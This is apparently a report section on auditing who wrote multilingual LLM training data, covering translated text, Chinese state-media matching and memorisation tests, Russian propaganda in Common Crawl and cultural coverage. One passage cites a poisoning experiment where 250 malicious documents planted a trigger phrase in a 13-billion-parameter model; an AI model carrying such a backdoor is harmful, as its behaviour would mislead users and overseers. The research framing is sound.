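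The toxic-language result is this study's closest measure of cultural loss, but the translated-only model also had less training text than the Indonesian-only one, which could explain part of the gap. Velasco and Roque say their work doesn't address whether cultural knowledge carries over. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) argues that translated corpora lack the names, idioms and everyday knowledge of the people who speak the language, but does not test this. A direct test would train two models that differ only in their share of translated text, then ask both about local food, law and history.

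Translated text can also affect which web pages developers keep. Common Crawl describes a 2026 conference paper in which a classifier trained on translated examples of good data filters web text in six small languages. Such a filter could favour translated pages over local writing. An auditor can check this by comparing what share of each it removes.

### The feared feedback loop

The loop described earlier for Wikipedia, in which translation systems learn from their predecessors' mistakes, could also operate across the wider web.

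Thompson and colleagues measured the beginning of this process, showing that low-quality translations were common in the web crawls developers train on. Earlier work they cite found that translation systems improve when developers filter bad sentence pairs out of web data, so poor translations evidently do some harm.

Experiments on systems that learn from their own output have had mixed results. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) studied back-translation, in which a system translates a sentence and then learns to turn the result back into the original. Initially weak systems often collapsed. Some copied the input, since a sentence copied twice comes back unchanged. Others gave the same output for every input. Mixing in randomly paired sentences from the two languages prevented both failures, but only in the right proportion.

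By contrast, *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that existing systems improved when trained on their own translations. The systems translated English into languages such as Wolof and Central Aymara and back again, and received a higher reward the closer the result was to the original English. Their translations improved on a separate test. They may have avoided collapse because they could already translate to some extent. Neither experiment is much like the web, where new systems learn from a mixture of human text and the output of many older systems.

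*Position* (2026), a paper on the threat to small languages, comes closer to testing the feared loop. It reports a simulation that added generated text to the data for several languages, and the small languages changed most. The paper calls the result preliminary and leaves open the effect on real small languages.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the full loop on the live web. It may not happen, because translation software has improved greatly and new translations could be better than the old ones already online. Each generation of systems would then learn from cleaner Swahili, though much of it would still be about American schools and flu shots.

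Researchers could test for the loop by training the same translation system on equal amounts of text from crawls from 2018, 2022 and 2026, and scoring each version on the same set of human translations. If the later versions did worse, and removing suspected machine translations from their training data closed the gap, that would be good evidence that the loop exists.

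## Tracing text to governments and their media

A newspaper article by a native speaker living in the country can still contain a government's words. China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that supervises the media, scripts articles that party and commercial newspapers publish on orders from the central government. An auditor who checked only where authors live and how well they write would count these articles as local journalism.

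*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to trace such text and measure its effects. Its six studies concern state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripted or selected for distribution.

### Matching web pages to state text

The team started with two collections of text that they could link to the Chinese state. One had 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and distributes approved news. They compared both with the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX:

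1. A program split each document into words and listed every sequence of five consecutive words.
2. It compared each web document's list with the lists from the state articles, using a measure called cosine similarity. This is 0 if two documents share no sequences and 1 if they have the same sequences in the same proportions.
3. It counted a web document as a match if it scored at least 0.2 with any state article.

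If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula is

similarity = c / √(a × b),

where a and b are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and c is the number they share. Suppose a web page has 900 sequences, a state article has 400, and they share 120. The similarity is 120 / √360,000, or 0.2, so the page just qualifies. A low threshold makes sense because a crawled page often includes menus, advertisements and other articles. But the method can still miss a short article on a long page. If the page contains the whole article, the similarity is √(b / a), which falls below 0.2 once the page has more than 25 times as many sequences as the article.

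To choose the threshold, the team had two research assistants read pairs of documents and judge whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Most matches therefore reflect copying, but the state article isn't always the original. For example, a government script and a law firm's website may both quote the same statute.

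The program matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at higher rates, from 3.3% to 24%, with the highest rate for meetings of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. An auditor should therefore calculate match rates by subject, since the 1.64% average hides that state text supplies much of what a model could learn about Chinese politics. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* also reports that rates varied by source, with mC4 the highest of CulturaX's five component collections at 2.1%.

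### Why lists of domains miss most of it

Searching for the addresses of government and news sites would take an auditor less work, but it would have missed most of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state text. They checked the matches against a list of 3,383 mainland Chinese news sites, plus government domains. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from these addresses, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The researchers think official wording spreads widely across the Chinese internet as people and organisations reuse it.

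Searching by address also finds different text from matching. As an earlier section reported, government domains supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents that have addresses, almost the same as the match rate. But even if every match from a known site came from a government site, the matches would cover less than a sixth of the government pages. A county's notice about road repairs, for example, has a government author but doesn't resemble a national news script. The auditor should therefore report both figures.

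Counting one source by its wording and another by its web address can exaggerate a comparison. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in a typical training set as Chinese Wikipedia. For that figure, the researchers counted state text by its wording but Wikipedia by its address, which misses copies of Wikipedia on other sites. When they matched Wikipedia's articles by their wording, they found them in 0.13% of the documents. By that measure, state-coordinated text is still about 12 times as common.

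### Testing commercial models for memorised text

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. Waight and colleagues looked for state text in that data with a memorisation test, in which they gave a model the start of a known text and checked whether it completed the text word for word.

The researchers used a statistical method to select 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. Many of the ordinary phrases were disclaimers, such as a notice that an article represents only its author's views. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and had it write the rest. To allow for small differences, they counted how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's ending into the real one, then divided by the length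 of the longer text. An ending counted as memorised if the result was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could need up to seven changes.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. This is good evidence that the models were trained on official wording, but it doesn't identify the source. Several of the phrases are slogans about "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", which a model could have learned from a university's website or a critic's essay. Waight and colleagues therefore also tested three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these passages, which are harder to explain as stock phrases because of their length.

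The percentages don't show how much of the state text was in the training data. Models can reproduce only a small part of what they have trained on. Earlier researchers estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised about 1% of its training data. A model that fails the test may still have trained on the text.

### How state text affects a model's answers

To find out whether such text makes a difference, the team continued the training of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 documents from a different collection:

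- newspaper articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in subject, year and length;
- CulturaX pages of similar length that didn't match any state-coordinated text.

All versions then received the same training in following English instructions. The team gave them 144 Chinese-language prompts about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each new version's answer with the original model's and judged which was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons.

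All three collections made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on CulturaX answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, in line with how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. A Japanese auditor may therefore have reason to check a model's Chinese training data as well.

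This experiment probably exaggerates the effect in commercial training. The state articles came at the end of the model's training, when text tends to have the most influence. A commercial developer would normally mix such articles into a far larger corpus.

### Differences between languages and countries

If state text mainly affects answers in its own language, a commercial model should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each was originally in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

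The team repeated the test with 828 prompts about six countries and used language models as judges. On China, the judges rated the answers to Chinese prompts more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A fifth study, which used real users' questions from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, also found more favourable answers in Chinese.

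The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. This rule leaves out languages such as Spanish and Arabic, whose text comes from many media systems. The team asked about 134 questions per country in both English and the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in its own language. As a control, the team asked about the United States and China. Those questions didn't produce the same pattern, so the models weren't simply friendlier to everyone in those languages.

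The correlation doesn't establish the cause, because countries without a free press also differ from other countries in wealth, in how much their people publish online, and perhaps in how many people support the government.

### Results from newer models

The models in the *Nature* article date from 2023 and 2024, so the team published reruns on a website. *Memorization Evidence* covers ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It reports that newer and larger models memorised more of the phrases, and that models still completed state phrases more often than ordinary ones.

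Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and received clearer instructions. The scoring program looks for the best match anywhere in the output, so a longer answer has more chances to match. The comparison between state and ordinary phrases is more reliable because both sets went through the same test.

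*Model Audit* repeats the comparison of Chinese and English prompts on nine newer models, all of which were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The gap was fairly small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose answer to the Chinese prompt was the more favourable one in 59% of comparisons. But this model, from a Chinese company, already praised China's political system in English. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. A small gap between languages can mean that a model has little bias or that it has the same strong bias in both.

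The reruns excluded questions that the models refused, whereas in the original study a refusal usually lost to the other answer, so the old and new percentages are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. In *Cross-National Audit*, the relationship with press freedom also held for newer models, though DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of those questions.

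### Could Chinese text favour China without state scripts?

People in China might write more favourably about their country than foreigners do even if the government scripted nothing. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since ordinary CulturaX pages also made the model more favourable. So scripted news probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Chinese and English.

The comparison with unscripted news is the best evidence that scripts have an effect of their own, because those articles covered similar subjects in the same years. But the state also controls the newspapers that published them. The CulturaX pages did not closely match state-coordinated text, but many of their writers were still subject to censorship. None of the three collections shows what Chinese speakers would write about the same events if they could publish freely. Adding Taiwanese newspaper articles would help,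 although Taiwanese writers have their own views of Beijing.

The developer's own choices are another possible cause. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares how models from China and elsewhere answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers, and these differences were larger than those between Chinese and English prompts. Chinese developers have to satisfy their regulators, so their models' answers are poor evidence about training data. Developers' choices are a weaker explanation for GPT and Claude, whose American developers have no obvious reason to make them more favorable to Beijing in Chinese.

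Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media best explains the six studies taken together. That seems reasonable for part of the effect, but the studies can't show how large a part. An auditor can be much more confident about the match rate, which measures the text directly.

### What censors removed

Matching can find only text that exists. Suppose a language has 500 web pages that praise a leader and 500 that criticise them. If the government adds 200 scripted pages of praise, 58% of the pages are favourable, and an auditor with the scripts can find all 200. If censors instead delete 400 of the critical pages, or self-censorship keeps those pages from being written, 83% of the pages are favourable, but matching cannot detect the missing pages.

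Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325 of them. A large web crawl would therefore be unlikely to avoid such sites by accident, but this count doesn't measure how many pages came from each site.

To look for effects on models, the team gave seven of them identically worded "tell me about" prompts in simplified characters, used in mainland China, and in traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where censorship has been less strict. The subjects included 582 keywords that trigger censorship in China, 500 political prisoners and, as a control, 491 neutral nouns.

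When asked in simplified Chinese characters about Uyghurs, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. When asked in traditional characters, it wrote about surveillance, camps and genocide.

The overall results were less clear. Ahmed and colleagues checked whether the answers in simplified characters expressed weaker opinions, whether a classifier labelled them as censored text more often, and whether their vocabulary linked the subjects less closely to positive and negative adjectives. With prompts in Chinese, every model showed at least one of these signs, but only GPT-4o showed all three. Refusals, however, were mostly more common in traditional characters (9,835) than in simplified ones (7,850). The classifier was trained on Baidu's censored encyclopedia and Chinese Wikipedia, so it may also respond to differences between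 them other than censorship, though it correctly labelled 91% of test news articles.

The neutral nouns help rule out general differences between the scripts, but not political ones, because people in Taipei and Beijing might disagree about the Communist Party even if both could write freely.

An auditor could list events using sources outside the censors' reach, such as foreign archives or interviews with emigrants, then count how many pages in the corpus mention each one. If pages from Taiwan often mention an event and pages from the mainland almost never do, censorship is a likely reason. Lack of interest is another, so the list should also include some local events that the authorities have no reason to hide.

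Removing state text from training data doesn't restore what censors took out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian web text by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses contrary views on some subjects, so the remaining text reflects a state-endorsed view and not "organic societal consensus". Such a filter keeps the model from learning the official version as the Russian view, but it may also discard what ordinary Russians managed to write on those subjects, leaving even less evidence of what they think.

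### Text that reaches an archive but perhaps not a model

Waight and colleagues write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of past government attempts to influence models through training data. Researchers suspect the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda, of trying to do this. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that the archive had only 37 of the network's English articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network's sites publish a directory of their pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to collect.

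Even if a single crawl of 2 billion pages contained all 40,000, they would make up only 0.002% of it. They could still matter for a claim that few other sites discuss, so the auditor should again count by subject.

DFRLab also ran memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. The tests included other Russian and Chinese propaganda for comparison.

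| Text | Found in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian broadcaster RT on supposed US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Pages from RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 in 2023 | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of sites tied to Chinese PR firms | Pages without the article text | No |
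| Press release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN | Yes | Almost word for word |
| English articles from the Pravda network | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Too recent to test |

Glassbridge shows most clearly that an archived address doesn't prove a model trained on the article. A visitor's browser has to run a program to load the article's text, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs. The archive therefore contains the pages without their articles, and an auditor who counted addresses would wrongly count those articles as archived.

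The RRN pages may have had readable text, but Meta could have filtered them out before training. The model may also have trained on them without memorising them, since models memorise repeated text more easily and the RT article had at least 17 copies. A failed memorisation test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The successful tests also leave some doubt about the source. CGTN distributed its press release through a commercial news service, so the model could have learned it from any of the sites that printed it. Similarly, RT's articles could still enter a corpus through other sites if RT's own domain were blocked.

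These results don't justify DFRLab's claim that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. But those documents made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is quite different from changing what they write about Ukraine.

Tests of chatbots can also be misleading about training data. *TildeOpen LLM* cites an audit in which ten chatbots repeated a pro-Russian network's false claims in about a third of their responses. A chatbot with web search can find a false claim online without having trained on it, so auditors studying training data should turn search off.

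### Foreign broadcasters in small languages

Democratic governments also fund news for foreign audiences, through broadcasters such as Voice of America and the BBC World Service. In languages with few professional newsrooms online, these broadcasters' articles can be an important source of text. The research dataset XL-Sum contains BBC articles with summaries in more than 40 languages, and another, Multilingual Open Text, contains Voice of America articles in a similar number.

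*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb2 and its English counterpart for pages from 1,183 state and public media addresses. It classified the outlets as controlled or independent using ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. The table shows results for some of the languages. Outlets without a rating account for some of the remaining pages.

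| Language | Share of pages from state or public media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Swahili | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State and public media supplied about 40,000 Hausa pages. Most Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, but Nigerian state outlets supplied only 323 pages in all languages other than English. Nearly all of these Hausa pages must therefore come from foreign broadcasters, most likely those of Britain, Germany and France, which all have Hausa services. Similarly, state and public media supplied about 57,000 Swahili pages, while state outlets in Tanzania and Kenya together supplied about 2,500 pages in languages other than English.

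These figures rely on a list of domains, so they miss articles reposted on other sites. In Chinese, Li and colleagues found state media in only 0.2% of pages, while Waight and colleagues, who matched wording, found it in 1.64%. The two teams examined different corpora, but reposted articles probably explain much of the difference. The list can also miss a broadcaster's own sites. Li and colleagues' sample entries give voanews.com for Voice of America, but the broadcaster's Hausa service publishes at voahausa.com. Unless the full list includes that address, the Hausa share is too low.

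The label "controlled" can also group outlets that contradict each other. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia from the independent group to the controlled one. Radio Free Asia and Chinese state outlets both publish in Uyghur, and their accounts of Xinjiang are almost opposite, but both would count as controlled in Li and colleagues' table. An auditor who wants to know what a model could learn from the Uyghur text has to break the 17.8% down by outlet.

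The relabelling also affects the trend in English, where state and public media make up well under 1% of pages. Controlled outlets' share of state and public media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025 under the 2025 ratings, and from 33% to 82% under the 2022 ratings, so the relabelling doesn't account for most of the rise. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers opting out of crawling, since pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed much less. When a public broadcaster blocks crawlers to protect its work, governments that want their text copied may supply a larger share of the remaining news text.

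Foreign broadcasters' text is usually by professional journalists who know the language well, and it can include stories that local media don't dare to publish. But an editor in London decides which Nigerian stories to cover, and some articles may be translations of English reports. For a sample of articles, the auditor should record who funds the outlet, whether its editors are independent, where the reporter works and whether an English version came first. A report from Kano by a local journalist and a translated story about British politics would both count as independent public media, but only the first adds a Nigerian author and subject matter to the corpus.

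## Judging whether the text represents the population

Once the auditor knows who wrote a language's text, they have to compare that finding with evidence from outside the corpus. A census can show whether the writers match the population, and an opinion survey can show whether they hold similar views. Topic coverage is harder to check, because there is no official list of what a people's text should be about.

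### Comparing authors with a census

In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020), Dunn and Adams compared two collections of text with United Nations population figures. One had 16.65 billion words from Common Crawl pages from 2014 to 2017, which they assigned to countries by web address suffix. The other had 4.14 billion words of tweets from the areas around 10,000 cities. The table shows representation ratios for six of their 16 regions, calculated from words instead of authors.

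| Region | People | Web words | Ratio | Words in tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.12 | 8.0% | 0.34 |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 0.59 | 2.3% | 0.10 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, except the south | 10.1% | 2.6% | 0.26 | 6.1% | 0.60 |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 2.6 | 19.9% | 3.5 |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 0.29 | 8.5% | 1.8 |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 11.4 | 7.8% | 3.3 |

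North America's 1.4% share of the web text is too low because the researchers had to leave out ".com" and similar addresses, and few American sites use ".us". Estonian sites use ".ee" a great deal, so Estonia's share is far too high. The web figures therefore partly measure how people register addresses. The tweets have a different gap because China blocks Twitter. South Asia's low share is a more reliable finding because it appears in both collections.

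Across countries, the amount of text in each collection had a correlation of only 0.39 with population. The two collections had almost no correlation with each other (0.05), so they must come from different people. When Dunn and Adams adjusted the population figures, the correlation with population rose to 0.49 for web text, adjusting for internet access, and to 0.60 for tweets, adjusting for income per person. But these adjustments also change the target population. A corpus that matches the world's internet users still leaves out everyone who is offline, and weighting people by income counts richer people more.

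Dunn and Adams also checked which languages the text contained. They counted a language as present in a country's text if it made up at least 5% of that text, and as spoken there if at least 5% of the people used it. Outside Russia and Eastern Europe, the web text seldom contained a language that was missing from the census. It was more common for the text to lack a language that many residents spoke, and this happened in several countries.

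Dunn has since built a much larger web collection, which *Mapping Languages* (2020) describes as having 423 billion words from 158 countries. As another check, *Representations of Language Varieties Are Reliable Given Corpus Similarity Measures* (2021) proposes testing whether web pages and tweets give the same picture of a national variety such as New Zealand English. If they do, an auditor can have more confidence in both, although they could also agree because educated city dwellers wrote most of each.

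The imbalance seems to carry over into models. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) tested six small models on English tweets from 927 places. They built each sample around the same 250 common words, to keep the subjects similar, and measured how well each model predicted the text. The models predicted text from the United States and Britain best and text from South and Southeast Asia worst. The ranking of places was largely the same for both model families, even though their training data differed.

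A country's average can also be misleading, since the fit varied about seven times as much between places in India as between places in Britain. Some results are hard to explain by authorship alone, since the models fitted English from Argentina and Mongolia better than English from Australia. The models tested are also much smaller and older than today's.

### Correcting the proportions

If one group wrote too little of a corpus, a developer can give its text more weight. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the text, or 1 / R. In Dunn and Adams's web collection, South Asian text would get a weight of 8.6 and Eastern European text a weight of 0.09. In a training set of the same size, the developer would use each South Asian page eight or nine times and keep about one Eastern European page in eleven. Dunn and colleagues mention GeoWAC, a collection that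 balances text geographically within each of 50 languages.

Large weights make a corpus depend on very few people. Suppose half of a language's speakers live in villages, but villagers wrote only 10 of the 1,000 documents in the corpus. To match the population, each village document needs a weight of 50, and each of the 990 city documents a weight of about 0.5. If one villager wrote five of the ten village documents, those five make up a quarter of the weighted corpus.

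Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information remains after weighting. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

These 1,000 documents are no more useful for estimating how common an opinion is than about 40 documents from a properly balanced sample (1,000² / 25,250 ≈ 40).

Reweighting also can't help a group that wrote nothing, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. Dunn and Adams had population figures for 199 countries but web text from only 166. South Asia has seven countries in their data, and only five have any web text. Multiplying the region's text by 8.6 would correct its total, but writers from those five countries would stand in for people in the other two.

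Reweighting also can't supply missing text within a group. If only teachers write in the villages, giving village text more weight makes the teachers' writing count for more but adds nothing by farmers. Reweighting works when the people who wrote resemble the rest of their group, and the corpus contains no evidence about whether they do. A developer who wants the farmers' words has to collect them, for example by recording interviews. Otherwise, the honest course is to claim that the text represents a narrower population.

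### Local authors and local subjects

Coverage depends on what people write about as well as how much they write. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Visualising the locality of participation and voice on Wikipedia* (2014) reports two measures for each region of the world. One is the share of edits to articles about the region that come from people there. The other is the share of edits from the region that go to articles about it.

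About three quarters of the edits to articles about Europe, North America and Oceania came from within those regions. For sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Middle East and North Africa, the figure was about a quarter. Asia was in between.

Of the edits from sub-Saharan Africa, 67% were about the region, so a lack of interest in local subjects doesn't explain the African figure. The cause was that there were too few edits. If Africans make 300 edits and 200 are about Africa, while outsiders make another 600 about Africa, then Africans have made only a quarter of the edits about Africa. In the Middle East and North Africa, a further cause was that many of the local editors' edits were about other parts of the world. Recruiting more editors could therefore improve coverage of sub-Saharan Africa more than coverage of the Middle East.

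These figures are 12 years old, and they describe edits, which vary greatly in size. Regional averages also hide differences within countries. *Not at Home on the Range* (2019) found that rural places have less locally produced content than cities, even per resident.

An editor's sources can come from elsewhere too. In *Barriers to the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information*, Sen, Ford and colleagues (2015) studied articles about places in 79 language editions. They recorded the locations of the editors and of the publishers of cited web pages, using a program that located publishers correctly 91% of the time. Countries with stronger scholarly publishing had more local sources. Someone in a country with few journals may therefore have to use foreign publications to write about their own town.

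Sen and colleagues also found that language can almost completely prevent local people from editing. Articles about a place in a language that few of its residents speak are probably written by outsiders. This gives developers a reason to look for text in local languages, though it doesn't show that the text is good.

Researchers' own datasets are similarly lopsided. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 datasets from language-technology papers. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data, most datasets about the country came from institutions abroad. Some of this work may be by emigrants, since an institution's location doesn't show where its researchers are from.

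The documentation was often too poor for the team to identify a country, and only 18% of the datasets had explicit evidence of one. When people checked 400 records from a first automated pass, they judged the country wrong in 187. The software had sometimes inferred the country from the language or from where the researchers worked.

### Measuring what the text is about

The best-known study of subject matter in a non-Western language is *Having Beer after Prayer?* by Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023). They collected about 20,000 names of foods, drinks, people, cities and other things that native speakers associated with Arab or Western culture. They also took sentences from Arabic social media posts and removed the name from each. One sentence is about the writer's Arab cooking, with the name of the dish left out.

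The team paired each Arab name with every Western one and scored a model by the percentage of pairs in which it rated the Western name more likely to fill the gap in a sentence. A model that used the context correctly should score close to 0%, because the sentences call for Arab names. The models mostly scored between 40% and 60%, and even those trained only on Arabic did badly.

To see whether training text was a cause of the Western preference, Naous and colleagues built a simple model from each of six Arabic collections. These models only count sequences of up to four words, so their preferences come directly from the text. The model built from Arabic Wikipedia had the strongest preference, followed by those built from international news and then web crawl. The models built from local news and tweets had the weakest.

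The tweets may have had an advantage because the test sentences also came from social media. Wikipedia had the opposite problem, since encyclopedia articles rarely describe things like what someone cooked today. The comparison between local and international news is more convincing because both collections are journalism. It suggests that who publishes the news affects which names a model learns to predict.

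Naous and Xu (2025) later found, in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, that the text is only part of the explanation. They gave models the same passages in Arabic and English and asked them to pick out a name. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 80.7% of Arab place names and 95.6% of Western ones. In English, it found 98.6% and 99.9%, respectively.

Models make mistakes with Arabic names partly because many of them are also ordinary words. The name of the dish *makloube*, for instance, also means "flipped". Models did worst on some of the names that occur most often in Arabic text, so adding more text about Arab life might not reduce these mistakes. A model's mistakes are therefore poor evidence that a subject is missing from the text, and an auditor should measure coverage in the text itself.

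Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, did this for CulturaX, the multilingual web corpus in which researchers had looked for Chinese state media. They sampled about 10,000 documents in most languages and used a language model to label whether each was cultural and which place it concerned. The table shows the most common places in the documents labelled cultural.

| Language | First | Second | Third |
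|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopia, 73.4% | Turkey, 2.9% | Eritrea, 2.4% |
| Arabic | Egypt, 18.7% | Saudi Arabia, 10.8% | Morocco, 5.7% |
| English | United States, 18.1% | India, 8.3% | United Kingdom, 4.5% |
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74.1% | Portugal, 10.7% | United States, 1.3% |
| Spanish | Spain, 31.5% | Mexico, 13.5% | Argentina, 12.5% |

The five leading places for Arabic are all Arab countries and make up 45% of the total. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding of a Western preference, because Sahu and colleagues counted the places that documents are about, while Naous and colleagues tested which names fit into particular sentences. Arabic web text could be largely about Arab countries and still mention pizza more often than *makloube*.

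For Spanish, the auditor can compare these shares with the native-speaker numbers used earlier for Wikipedia's editors. Spain's share of the coverage is about 3.5 times its share of native speakers, Argentina's is 1.4 times and Mexico's is about half. The ratios for very active Wikipedia editors were 3.7, 1.7 and 0.44. The corpora and years differ, so the match could be partly luck, but we would expect it if people write mostly about their own countries.

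The human annotators who checked the labels agreed much more about places than about culture. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.47 and 0.94 on whether a text concerned a place, depending on the language, and between 0.24 and 0.57 on the type of culture. An auditor can therefore trust the geographic labels more than the cultural ones, which the model gave to 65% of CulturaX documents.

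*Dataset Geography* (2021) uses a simpler method, in which software finds the names in a text and looks up their countries in Wikidata. This misses topics that people discuss without using names, such as how to greet an elder. Neither method shows who wrote a text. Amharic articles about Ethiopia, for example, can come from a foreign broadcaster's Amharic service.

There is some direct evidence that coverage affects what models write. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public, on food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model produced more specific items, evidently remembered from training, for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some that appeared rarely.

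### Comparing views with surveys

To test for agreement, researchers usually take questions from a survey such as the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family and politics. They ask a model these questions, for example whether sex before marriage is acceptable in China, and compare its answers with those of the survey's respondents.

Naous and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Wang and colleagues and by Masoud and colleagues, in which models tended to give answers that reflected Western values even in Chinese, Korean or Slovak. Sahu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rystrøm and colleagues that found no correlation between a model's ability in a language and its cultural alignment. If that holds generally, a developer can't infer from a model's fluent Korean that its answers reflect what Koreans think.

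But these tests are weak evidence about any one language's corpus. A model learns from text in many languages, and developers then train it further on examples of good answers. Sahu and colleagues found that only 12% of a popular set of such examples was cultural, as was less than 1% of a set for teaching reasoning. Western answers in Korean could therefore come from the Korean text, the English text or the later training. Even answers that closely match local text might reflect a government's views, as the 37-country test suggests.

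Comparing the text itself with a survey would be more direct, but such studies seem to be rare. An auditor could collect passages that express a view on a survey question, have local readers classify them, and compare the results with the survey answers. The comparison should cover the whole range of answers as well as the average:

| Answer | Survey | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 25% | 45% |
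| Unsure | 50% | 10% |
| In favour | 25% | 45% |

The average view is the same in both columns of this invented example, but 40% of the passages would need a different answer to match the survey. Such a gap is quite likely in practice, because people with strong opinions have more reason to write. Surveys are also imperfect evidence, especially where people are afraid to answer honestly.

### What Wikipedia's editions add of their own

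A model can learn much about speakers' outlook from their language's Wikipedia edition only if that edition is more than a translation of the others. Chen, whose check for automated articles came up earlier, tested how differently 20 editions describe the same concepts. The study covers the opening sections of 2,799 Wikipedia articles on religion, politics, popular culture and science, plus a neutral set of elements, numbers, colours, animals and natural features.

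Chen used software that, like LASER in the study of translated web text, gives sentences with similar meanings similar numbers in any language. The distance between two articles then indicates how differently they describe a concept. But the software handles some pairs of languages better than others. Even for the neutral concepts, the average distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian and 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. Chen therefore subtracted each pair's neutral average from its other distances:

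calibrated distance = distance for the concept − average distance for neutral concepts in the same two languages.

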